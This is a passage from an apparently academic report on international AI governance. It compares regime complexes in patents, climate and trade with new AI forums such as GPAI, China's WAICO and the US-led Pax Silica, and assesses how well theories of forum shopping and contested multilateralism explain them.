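The countermove also led to changes within the WTO. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, all WTO members affirmed that governments should interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health and access to medicines. In 2003 they waived two of the agreement's conditions on compulsory licences, subject to safeguards. They proposed a permanent amendment in 2005, but it was still awaiting ratification when Shaffer and Pollack wrote.

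When developing countries blocked its attempts to strengthen patent rules further in the WTO, the United States moved to negotiating with them one at a time. The resulting bilateral agreements left the Doha Declaration in place but committed the countries that signed them to stronger protection than TRIPS requires, so they are known as "TRIPS-plus". *Back to Bilateralism* interprets these deals as a way to roll back what developing countries had gained under TRIPS. It also suggests that TRIPS may have been only a pause in a much older American habit of bargaining bilaterally.

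Helfer himself warned that governments can satisfy campaigners by acting in bodies with weak enforcement, while avoiding action where it would have real consequences. Industrialized states might then benefit from regime shifting, because it draws their opponents' time and attention away from the WTO and WIPO. Raustiala and Victor similarly describe the biodiversity convention as a "holding pen" for demands that powerful states wanted to keep out of trade law. A later section discusses whether weaker states gain overall from having many forums.

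### How much of this applies to AI?

The disputes over seeds and medicines centered on binding treaties, especially TRIPS. Most international AI texts are voluntary, so the four conjectures should not all apply equally well to AI.

Path dependence should carry over to AI forums. Negotiators reuse existing language, as the G20 did with the OECD's AI principles, because it saves time and has already survived one round of objections. Both reasons apply to non-binding texts too. But non-binding texts are easier to abandon, so early AI texts may constrain later ones less than UPOV constrained TRIPS.

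Governments will probably keep looking for favourable forums, since voluntary ones are easy to join and leave, but they have less to gain from doing so. The United States went to the trade talks because it could offer market access in exchange for rules that the WTO would enforce, and none of the general AI bodies makes a comparable exchange possible.

The conjecture about legal inconsistency seems the least likely to transfer to AI forums. A government with two contradictory legal obligations has to act because it can't fulfil both, but a government that has endorsed two contradictory declarations can leave them as they are. Shaffer and Pollack give an example from labour standards. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, adopted in 2000, are explicitly voluntary, while norms adopted by a UN human rights body in 2003 state what companies "shall" do. Different groups had promoted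 each text, and a company could follow the weaker one without a court punishing it for breaching the other. Contradictions between AI declarations could last for years in the same way.

The FAO's undertaking is evidence against this view. It was voluntary too, yet governments reinterpreted it twice to remove contradictions. They may have done so because several had binding duties to plant breeders under UPOV. If so, similar pressure in AI will appear where voluntary texts overlap with binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, WTO rules or the Council of Europe convention once it takes effect. Governments may even write voluntary texts to weaken binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found that states and others used soft law in security to undermine long-standing rules on the use of force.

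Negotiations over voluntary texts can also be contentious. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree about who gains and loses, soft-law forums lose their usual advantages of open discussion and learning, and governments fight over the wording as they would over a treaty. The United States did this in the WHO over medicines. Its refusal to endorse the 2025 Paris summit's statement on AI suggests that governments can take non-binding AI language just as seriously.

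Learning through implementation is the hardest part of the comparison with AI to judge. AI principles are at least as vague as the plant rules in TRIPS, so much is left to settle in practice. But the gene banks had to decide what to do every time someone asked for a sample, and those decisions exposed the faults in the rules. A declaration on safe AI produces similar experience only if developers or regulators try to apply it, for instance by deciding which tests a system must pass before release. The process was also slow. The treaty that dealt with the gene banks came nine years after the biodiversity convention, and most of the main AI texts are less than nine years old.

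## What do climate and trade show about living with many institutions?

Climate governance is about 25 years older than AI governance. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialized countries, in 1997. Supporters hoped the protocol would become one comprehensive system. But it placed no obligations on developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and many other arrangements developed around it.

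Victor, who had co-written the study of seeds, and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to explain this outcome in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2010). They place international arrangements on a continuum. At one end, a single institution regulates the whole area through comprehensive, hierarchical rules. Next come nested regimes with an identifiable core, then loosely coupled regimes, which have links but no overall design. At the other end, the institutions have no core and few or no links. Keohane and Victor call the loosely coupled kind a "regime complex".

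By 2010 the regime complex for climate included the UN convention, the G20, the World Bank, a scientific panel, California's emissions law and many bilateral deals. Some of its most useful parts had purposes other than climate. For example, studies suggested that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had done much more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit warming gases.

### Why climate governance settled in the middle

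Keohane and Victor's functional reason is that climate change consists of several different problems. Even countries that do nothing benefit from lower emissions, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Developing countries want compensation for their costs. Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, poses the opposite problem because one country might go ahead alone, and the others need a way to stop it.

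Even the temptation to leave emission cuts to others has no single remedy. Keohane and Victor describe four situations in which states or companies have overcome this kind of problem:

- Moving first is profitable. A company may invest in clean technology because it hopes to dominate a new market.
- Acting brings other benefits. Cutting soot improves local health and also slows warming.
- Members can shut others out. After the 1973 MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, compliance rose sharply because major ports could exclude ships that broke the rules.
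- The group is small. The few countries in the North Pacific fur seal treaty could watch one another and respond to cheating.

Each situation favours a different set of members, so one institution would struggle to cover them all.

The strategic reason is that governments with similar interests form a club and keep its benefits for themselves, and the concessions needed to bring in everyone else may outweigh the gains. But the governments that invest most in new institutions also want to link issues. Those seeking deep emission cuts have to compensate reluctant competitors, and carbon markets can raise far more money for this than foreign aid. These governments therefore tie compensation to emission rules, which stops the field from fragmenting completely.

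The organizational reason for having many climate institutions is that countries became serious about climate change at different times, and the early ones built institutions that suited them. The European Union designed its domestic policies around Kyoto's targets and did not want to start again. When the United States preferred another approach, running both was easier than reopening the negotiations, and the 2009 Copenhagen conference explicitly allowed for this.

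### Six criteria for a good regime complex

Keohane and Victor think that only some collections of institutions are adequate. They propose six criteria for judging them and apply these to the period from 1997 to 2008, when Kyoto's institutions dominated.

| Criterion | Meaning | Problem in the Kyoto period |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some economic competitors had binding limits and others had none |
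| Accountability | Others can hold an actor to standards, judge its conduct and impose sanctions | Many states had no obligations to answer for |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate and members comply reasonably well | No credible way to enforce compliance |
| Determinacy | Anyone can readily find out what the rules require | No mandatory procedure for settling disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would overturn the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied |
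| Epistemic quality | The rules match scientific knowledge, managers are accountable, and members can revise the rules | The process was highly political and the rules were hard to change |

Coherence is close to what this report calls complementary fragmentation. The criteria can conflict. For example, investors in a power station want rules that stay the same for decades, which favours determinacy and sustainability, but new scientific findings may require changing them. Keohane and Victor don't say how to weigh the criteria in such cases, only that a complex that scores higher on balance is likely to be more effective.

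### Can a regime complex beat a single regime?

Keohane and Victor accept that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better than a regime complex, but they claim that a complex that meets the criteria can be better than any comprehensive regime governments would agree to. In a November 2010 lecture, Keohane more bluntly advised governments to "make the best of a bad situation."

Much of their evidence comes from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, which let investors earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent genuine cuts. Reform was difficult because the mechanism had no rival and many governments could block changes. Kazakhstan spent over a decade trying to join the group of countries with emission targets so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the other parties did not let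 it in. The convention had no formal voting rules for years because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

They argue that separate institutions can fit their rules to each problem and change at different speeds. When nobody knows the best policy, governments can try several and keep the ones that work. With carbon credits, for example, countries would set their own quality rules and trade only with countries whose rules are at least as strict.

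This comparison is a little generous to regime complexes. Keohane and Victor warn against comparing real complexes with imaginary comprehensive regimes, but they judge the single credit system by its record and the competing systems by their design. Buyers often want the cheapest credits, so competition could lower standards. They would make buyers liable for worthless credits, which might prevent this, but somebody would have to enforce the liability. The Belfer Center's January 2010 summary of their paper also ranks the climate arrangements of that time, which were a real regime complex, low on all six criteria.

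Critics reply that dispersal weakens both ambition and accountability. *Fragmentation* (2016), a chapter in a handbook on climate governance, accepts that many institutions allow more experiments but finds considerable gaps in coordination and legitimacy. The Asia-Pacific Partnership shows how ambition can suffer. The Bush administration created this six-country club after being criticized for abandoning Kyoto. Most members, including the United States, China and India, had no binding Kyoto targets, and the club offered them cooperation on technology instead. Accountability suffers because a club has no authority over outsiders, and countries outside it may be harmed by its members' emissions without having any say in its rules.

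Keohane and Victor concede that forum shopping could in principle cause a race to the bottom. In the published version of their paper (2011), they also see little reason to expect that the emerging regime complex will cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives some support to both sides. It let each country write its own pledge, and 184 had done so by the time the conference opened. Keohane and Victor wanted this kind of flexibility, and participation was nearly universal. But analysts expected global emissions to keep rising until 2030 even if every country kept its pledge. Governments also achieved this flexibility inside the UN convention, so it does not always require separate institutions.

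### The UN climate convention as coordinator

Keohane and Victor proposed a smaller role for the convention, as an umbrella over other efforts. It would keep the tasks that need every country, such as setting common standards for reporting emissions and providing a forum for broad decisions. Enforcement would apply to the deeper commitments that smaller groups make.

In *Building Productive Links between the UNFCCC and the Broader Global Climate Governance*, Betsill, Dubash and colleagues (2015) developed this into the idea of a "coordinating node." They distinguish two kinds of link between the convention and other initiatives. In a division-of-labour link, one body hands a task to another that is better placed to do it. For example, the convention has an agreement with the Global Environment Facility, a fund that helps run the convention's financial mechanism. In a catalytic link, one body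 changes what it does so that another can work better. For example, the board of the Clean Development Mechanism invited project developers to propose their own methods for measuring emission cuts and then approved or rejected them, instead of negotiating a single standard.

Assigning a task to an institution does not guarantee that it will act. Governments gave the UN's civil aviation agency responsibility for aviation emissions, but by 2015 it had taken no meaningful action. Betsill and colleagues attribute this to a clash of principles, since the agency treats all countries equally while the climate convention expects more from richer ones. The convention also has less authority than the WTO, which had begun to hear cases about low-carbon technology.

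*Fragmentation* goes further and recommends common monitoring and financing criteria for the various technology initiatives. Betsill and colleagues believe that coordination makes climate governance more effective, but they present this as a view to investigate and do not measure it. *Order out of Chaos* (2020) offers some evidence that other bodies look to a public core for guidance. Its network analysis of private rules for managing carbon found that public rules anchor them and that some private rules rank above others. A shared way to count carbon is useful but doesn't by itself reduce emissions.

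### Where to bring a trade dispute

Unlike climate, trade started with largely integrated rules. Keohane and Victor say the rules stayed that way until around 2000 because members gained a lot and readily extended those gains to one another. Regional agreements then gave some governments a second place to sue.

Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a complainant choosing a forum considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as its chance of winning. A regional ruling affects the complainant's trade with a few partners, while a WTO ruling affects its trade with every member. The precedent may help it sue others later, or help others sue it.

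A simple formula captures the reasoning. Let p be the chance of winning, W the value of the win itself, A the value of the precedent in cases the complainant may bring later, and D its cost in cases that others may bring against the complainant. Leaving out legal fees and the harm from losing, the expected value of suing is

V = p × (W + A − D)

Suppose W is 10 in both forums. In the regional forum, p is 0.6, A is 2 and D is 3, so V is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. In the global forum, p is 0.9, A is 4 and D is 10, so V is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. With these invented numbers, the complainant should sue regionally even though it is more likely to win globally. If D exceeded W + A in both forums, it should not sue.

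In one of the two disputes Busch examines, the United States moved in 1996 to impose safeguards, temporary import restrictions that protect a struggling industry, on brooms made from broom corn. Mexico could complain under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) or at the WTO, but not both, and it chose NAFTA. Gantz (1999), in *Dispute Settlement Under the NAFTA and the WTO*, describes what followed.

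Mexico argued that the safeguards broke both NAFTA and world trade rules. The main question was which companies made up the American industry. The US trade commission had counted only makers of corn brooms, who were losing customers to makers of plastic ones, and this made it easier to find that the industry had suffered. The panel ruled in January 1998 that the commission had not properly justified its definition.

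The United States had also argued that a NAFTA panel could not apply the WTO's rules on safeguards. The panel avoided this question by reasoning that the relevant NAFTA and WTO rules were the same in substance, so it could rely on NAFTA alone. Gantz speculates that the two governments agreed to this, perhaps because a decision based on WTO law could have influenced later WTO panels. That would fit Busch's theory well, but Gantz offers no direct evidence of the motive.

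Mexico won the case, but the ruling may have had little to do with President Clinton's decision to lift the safeguards in December 1998. Mexico had already retaliated with tariffs on American wine, furniture and glass, and the affected American companies were pressing their government to give way. Clinton's proclamation mentioned neither NAFTA nor the panel.

Busch's other case, an American complaint about Canada's treatment of foreign magazines, went to the WTO. Davis (2009) argues in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* that the most difficult trade issues tend to end up there, while governments settle easier ones bilaterally. If so, trouble at the WTO affects the disputes that most need a neutral judge.

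### How the WTO lost its appeals court

In the WTO, a panel decides a dispute first, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs at least three filled to hear a case. When governments founded the WTO, they removed the defendant's power to block a panel. But they left appointments to the Appellate Body to consensus, so any WTO member could still block an appointment.

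The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, arguing that its judges exceeded their mandate. St. James, in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, includes a case that Brazil brought against American cotton subsidies among the rulings the United States objects to. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals.

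WTO panels continued to work, but a government that loses can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The appeal suspends the panel's ruling, and nobody can decide the appeal, so diplomats call this appealing "into the void." The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* cites a WTO count of 32 rulings appealed this way by April 2025.

The United States has used the same method. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled against American tax credits that gave a bonus for using domestic content (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*), and the United States appealed. It also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 23 June, it had blocked the proposal 98 times (Moroses, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*).

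In March 2020, the EU and 15 other members agreed to a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they send appeals to arbitrators. The WTO's dispute rules already allowed arbitration, so these members did not need American consent. The first case was a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The law-firm site International Arbitration reports a second award, on China's enforcement of intellectual property rights.

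The arrangement applies only to members that join it. The guest post *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* explains that the United States rejects it for repeating the overreach it saw in the Appellate Body, while India argues that a voluntary group undermines decision by consensus. In disputes that involve either country, the losing party can therefore still "appeal into the void", to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case.

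Trade law has continued to operate even though its central appeals body is blocked. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative. But the members that most wanted binding appeals now have them mainly with one another, and the country that blocked the Appellate Body has largely escaped its review. In the formula, W has fallen at the WTO for anyone suing a government outside the arrangement, which should make regional forums and direct bargaining more attractive.

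### How far AI is comparable

Keohane and Victor's three reasons fit AI fairly well. Testing frontier systems and giving poorer countries access to computing power are different problems, and they matter most to different governments. The OECD and the EU also produced their texts early and have reasons to keep them. A single AI regime therefore seems unlikely soon. This doesn't mean the existing bodies work well together, and a later section assesses them against the six criteria.

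Busch's argument is less relevant for now because the general AI bodies do not rule on disputes. But governments may still worry about precedent. For example, a government that let foreign experts inspect its AI developers under a bilateral deal would face fewer demands for similar inspections than one that accepted them at the UN.

The WTO's experience shows that one government could disable a central AI body if appointments required consensus. Majority voting would avoid this, but the United States or China might then refuse to join. Governments would also have less law to rely on if an AI body were disabled. The trade arbitrators inherited a binding treaty and more than two decades of case law, whereas most international AI texts are voluntary.

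AI also changes much faster than trade law or the climate. This makes flexible institutions more valuable, since fixed rules go out of date quickly, but it also leaves less time to try several policies and keep the best. The broom dispute took 17 months from Mexico's first request to the panel's final report, and AI companies can release several generations of systems in that time. By the time governments learned which safety test worked, it might no longer suit the newest systems, and they could have the disorder of many experiments without learning much from them.

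The small number of leading AI developers is more encouraging. Keohane and Victor note that slowing climate change requires billions of people to change their habits. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI, so the American and Chinese governments might be able to monitor each other, an approach that worked for fur seals. Training an AI system is probably harder to observe than a seal hunt, though. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could also deny them to developers that ignore safety rules, much as ports turned away polluting ships.

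When few actors matter, each absence does more harm. The EU and its partners can use their trade appeals arrangement without the United States, and emission cuts by some countries slow warming a little even if others do nothing. But a single frontier AI developer outside the rules could cause a disaster. In this respect, the risk from frontier AI is more like geoengineering than emissions, because governments have to stop a few actors from going ahead. An agreement that lacked either the United States or China would leave much of that risk in place.

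## Why do states keep founding new AI forums?

When China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, governments could already discuss AI in the UN, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO and a series of summits. A new organization takes years of negotiation and needs staff and money, so its founders must expect it to provide something the existing bodies don't.

States may found new forums because new tasks need new bodies. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design institutions to suit the cooperation problem they face. On this functional view, states create a new forum when no existing forum handles a problem. The network of AI safety institutes fits this view quite well, because several governments had recently set up institutes to test advanced AI systems and no older organization specialized in comparing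 their methods.

The other answer is dissatisfaction. Some states dislike the rules, members or leaders of the existing bodies and want a forum of their own.

### Contested multilateralism

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane set out the second answer in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). Keohane's work with Victor on climate explains why a field ends up with many institutions. Morse and Keohane ask why a particular group of states turns against one institution and uses another to challenge it. They call this contested multilateralism, and it has three conditions:

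- An institution already governs the area, with established rules and practices.
- A dissatisfied coalition moves its efforts to a different institution. The coalition can include outsiders, international organizations and campaign groups.
- The rules or practices of the challenging institution conflict with the existing ones or change them significantly.

A coalition engages in regime shifting when it uses an existing institution to challenge another, as developing countries did when they took patent questions to the World Health Organization. If it has to build a new institution to do so, the strategy is called competitive regime creation. Germany and other supporters of renewable energy founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

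A dissatisfied coalition can first demand reform and threaten to leave. If the threat is credible, the existing institution may agree to reform. If it doesn't, the coalition will probably look for another institution with a suitable mandate and voting rules, since using one takes less effort than building one, and create a new institution only if it finds none.

Each explanation predicts different evidence. With regime shifting, governments whose demand failed in one body should take it to another existing body. With competitive regime creation, there should be complaints about an existing body, a new body whose rules differ on the disputed points, and few of the old body's main supporters among the founders. With a purely functional founding, the new body should do something no other body does, and most of the states that need it done should join.

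The condition about conflicting rules matters most because almost any new organization can look like a protest against something. States can meet the other two conditions just by expressing dissatisfaction and meeting elsewhere.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), launched in June 2020, is a good test of the functional explanation because its founders gave a functional reason for creating it. Canada and France wanted to bring researchers and officials together on practical projects to close the gap between AI theory and policy.

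GPAI's work was useful, but the OECD could probably have done it without a separate organization, since it supplied both GPAI's principles and its secretariat. Members later folded most of the work into the OECD.

The membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is easier to explain politically. Guey and colleagues point out that its founding statement tied GPAI to human rights and the democratic values its members shared. To join, a state had to declare that it already held those values, which in practice kept China out. The United States at first stayed away because it feared the partnership would burden American companies with rules. It joined in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented shared democratic principles as a counter to China's use of technology.

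GPAI's founding doesn't fit competitive regime creation either. Its founders had no dispute with the OECD, and in 2020 China led no AI organization for them to challenge. Canada and France wanted to lead on AI, and the United States eventually wanted a club of democracies. Neither motive requires a new task or a failed institution, so Morse and Keohane's theory and the functional theory together don't explain every founding.

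### What the founders signed in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organization's aims include international cooperation on AI and global AI governance.

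Eight more countries soon signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories and groups Russia with Asia.

| Region | Founding signatories, 16 July 2026 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
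| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. That month, China became the first signatory to ratify the agreement. WAICO was still not running, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) that China would keep working to bring it into operation.

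In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, another report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, Sun and Zhou (2026) write that the agreement covers the organization's principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. They also describe three priorities for the organization. The first is helping countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is a platform that matches supply with demand, promotes industrial cooperation and supports open-source AI. The third is supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy.

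WAICO may also write standards. The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the harmonization of technical standards among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Sun and Zhou don't mention standards and stress that joining will not place unnecessary limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The two accounts are compatible if the standards are voluntary.

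Neither the Foreign Ministry's account nor Xinhua's includes a budget or the amount members will pay. President Xi Jinping made the clearest related promise, offering 5,000 AI training places to people from developing countries over five years. That is about a thousand a year for the whole developing world, which is modest for a world organization.

WAICO is legally separate from the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua reports that members will explore cooperation with the UN. For now, WAICO's relationship with the UN consists mainly of goodwill and shared aims.

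### Is WAICO competitive regime creation?

Guey and colleagues think WAICO fits Morse and Keohane's concept of contested multilateralism. There is certainly dissatisfaction with existing institutions. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented, and gives developing countries far too little representation. Adding another organization is an odd way to reduce fragmentation, but the complaint about representation is easier to defend, because the G7, GPAI and the network of safety institutes all exclude China and most developing countries.

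A further grievance arose in June 2026, when Washington abruptly imposed export controls on two leading Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that G7 leaders were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" in the same week that China invited every country to join its organization. The controls came almost a year after China proposed the organization, so they can't explain the proposal, but they may have helped China recruit members.

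The theory explains China's alternatives less well. China could already work through the UN. The General Assembly had adopted China's AI resolution without a vote in 2024, around 80 countries had joined the group of friends China led with Zambia, and the Global Digital Compact included a commitment to an AI dialogue open to all. China also used BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Asian security group. Under the theory, a state with so many suitable forums should have less need to build a new one.

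China worked through existing institutions and also founded a new one in Shanghai, which suggests that regime shifting and competitive regime creation are less like alternatives than the theory implies. The new organization offers China a better chance of influence over staffing and the work programme than the UN does, without the United States there to object.

Morse and Keohane's condition about conflicting rules has not yet been met. WAICO has published no standards that contradict those of the ITU, the OECD or anyone else, and its members have not left other AI bodies to join it. At most, WAICO is an attempt at competitive regime creation. A technical standard that Chinese suppliers followed and others rejected would be much better evidence of a competing regime than the speeches in Shanghai.

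### A map of fifteen instruments

Guey and colleagues, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Rio de Janeiro, tried to work out where WAICO fits among existing bodies before WAICO had done anything. They placed fifteen instruments and institutions on two axes. The first is membership breadth, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. The second is the orientation index introduced earlier, which sets sovereignty, development and openness against rights and safety.

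They also scored how much of an organization each body has, from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. The table shows ten of the fifteen bodies.

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Organization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
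| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

On this map, the Western-led bodies lean towards rights and safety and have fairly narrow membership. The BRICS and African Union texts lean towards sovereignty and development but are also limited to their own groups. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine a strong emphasis on these priorities with open membership. The team concludes that China designed WAICO to fill a position that no established organization held.

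A separate score for development supports China's complaint. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies received the top mark for attention to the gap between countries with and without AI capacity, while six of the other seven did. The score measures what texts emphasize, not whether anyone has narrowed the gap.

Whether the corner of the map is empty depends partly on where one draws its edges. The index runs from −2 to +3, so its midpoint is +0.5, and UNESCO's recommendation, at +1.0 and open to all, is slightly on WAICO's side. The corner is empty only if it starts above +1.0. The ITU would be another candidate, since nearly every state belongs to it and its mandate includes closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues left it out and argue that it would land near the centre, because it is a technical agency and not a general AI body. That is reasonable, but it narrows their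 claim to general-purpose AI organizations.

WAICO's score is the least certain. The team based it on a founding statement, which can promise something to everyone. It scored several other bodies from negotiated legal texts, which record what governments were willing to accept. Independent coders might also disagree with the team, and a change of half a point on two principles would move WAICO to +1, level with UNESCO.

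The July agreement has already made the organization score out of date. WAICO now has decision procedures and a list of members, so it should earn more than one point, though according to official accounts it would still lack a secretariat and a budget.

### Three predictions and the actual founders

Unusually for work on a new institution, the June 2026 draft included predictions that others could check within weeks. It expected that:

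- WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies.
- The founding arrangements would set no political or values-based condition for entry.
- Few members of WAICO would also belong to GPAI.

The list of founders fits the prediction about developing countries. None of the 29 is in the G7 or the OECD, nor are any of the eight later signatories. But the prediction was not very risky, because reports about the regions China had invited were already circulating when it was made.

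"Largely absent" is a fair description of the group as a whole, but many signatories also have ties to Western-led efforts. Kenya and Vietnam belong to the G7's Hiroshima Friends Group, Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened for signature.

The prediction about entry conditions also looks correct. Xinhua's account refers to sovereign equality and mutual respect, and the founders include democratic Brazil and undemocratic Belarus. The official summaries mention no political test for membership, but only the membership clause could confirm that there is none.

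Three of WAICO's founders were also in GPAI: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. GPAI had 28 member states besides the EU, so the two bodies together include 54 states (29 + 28 − 3). Using the ratios from the earlier comparison of AI bodies:

J = 3/54 = 0.06 and C = 3/28 = 0.11

Both are low, as predicted, but two groups of this size would have a low overlap by chance alone. Of 29 states drawn at random from the UN's 193 members, about four would belong to GPAI (29 × 28/193 = 4.2). Three is only slightly fewer, so the result is weak evidence that states are choosing opposite sides.

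The OECD is a better comparison. If WAICO's 29 members were drawn at random from the 193 UN member states, about six would be among the OECD's 38 members (29 × 38/193 = 5.7), but none are. This is fairly strong evidence that rich democracies stayed away, even though the prediction about GPAI doesn't show it.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also been founding forums. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including Germany, the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

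The summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which commits the United States and 34 other countries to a pro-growth approach to AI. More governments were willing to sign this general statement than to join the supply-chain initiative, which had 24 signatories.

Pax Silica mainly concerns the materials and equipment needed to build AI and who can be relied on to supply them, while WAICO concerns access to AI and help in using it. Pax Silica's next project is a platform to check where chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals come from and to speed up their shipment. A pilot will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The State Department has offered funding through three agreements, ranging from $1 million to $50 million, with money it had repurposed from a semiconductor programme.

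The functional explanation fits Pax Silica better than GPAI. Existing AI bodies don't manage chip shipments, and a small group of producers and ports can do so without everyone else. But the choice of partners is also political, since one aim is to rely less on China. As with GPAI in 2020, the founders' rival is a country, not an institution, so this isn't competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense. The joint statement comes closer, because it promotes a norm about AI policy that some other forums might dispute.

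Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later, apparently seeing no need to choose between them. A country can sell minerals through Pax Silica and send officials to WAICO for training, as long as none of the founders objects.

### Competitor, complement or caucus?

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a contribution to multilateralism. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls it a response to developing countries that want to close the digital and "intelligent" divide. Xi said that no single country should develop AI alone. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a statement from China's embassy in Washington that Beijing opposes ideological lines and technological barriers. On this view, WAICO threatens nobody, because members can work with anyone they like and the UN keeps its leading role.

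A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's AI diplomacy begins with promises of partnership and ends in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and inferior Chinese standards. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardization for European bodies, leaves open whether WAICO membership will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by default. It notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

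*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive and a complementary reading of how WAICO relates to the UN. In the competitive reading, China is building a parallel institution to set standards and create dependencies before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO could work with the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, because its plans for training, data and computing power closely match the fund's. Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about intent and the complementary one about substance, and he recommends that Western states take part as observers instead of boycotting WAICO.

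Some of WAICO's signatories seem wary of depending on China. The head of Tanzania's ICT commission told Capelouto that America was ahead in AI and China was catching up, and described a national model on which startups could build with either country's technology. Tanzania was already familiar with Chinese offers, since Chinese firms had built its fibre network with Chinese state loans. It signed the WAICO agreement within days of the article's publication. Cameroon, a founding signatory, is testing a small model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. These are only two governments, but neither treats signing as a promise to buy Chinese technology.

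Guey and colleagues prefer to see WAICO as a caucus in which developing countries agree on a common position and carry it into larger forums. Its membership fits that view, but the view doesn't explain why states needed a new organization. China and Zambia's group of friends at the UN already does this and has about twice as many members.

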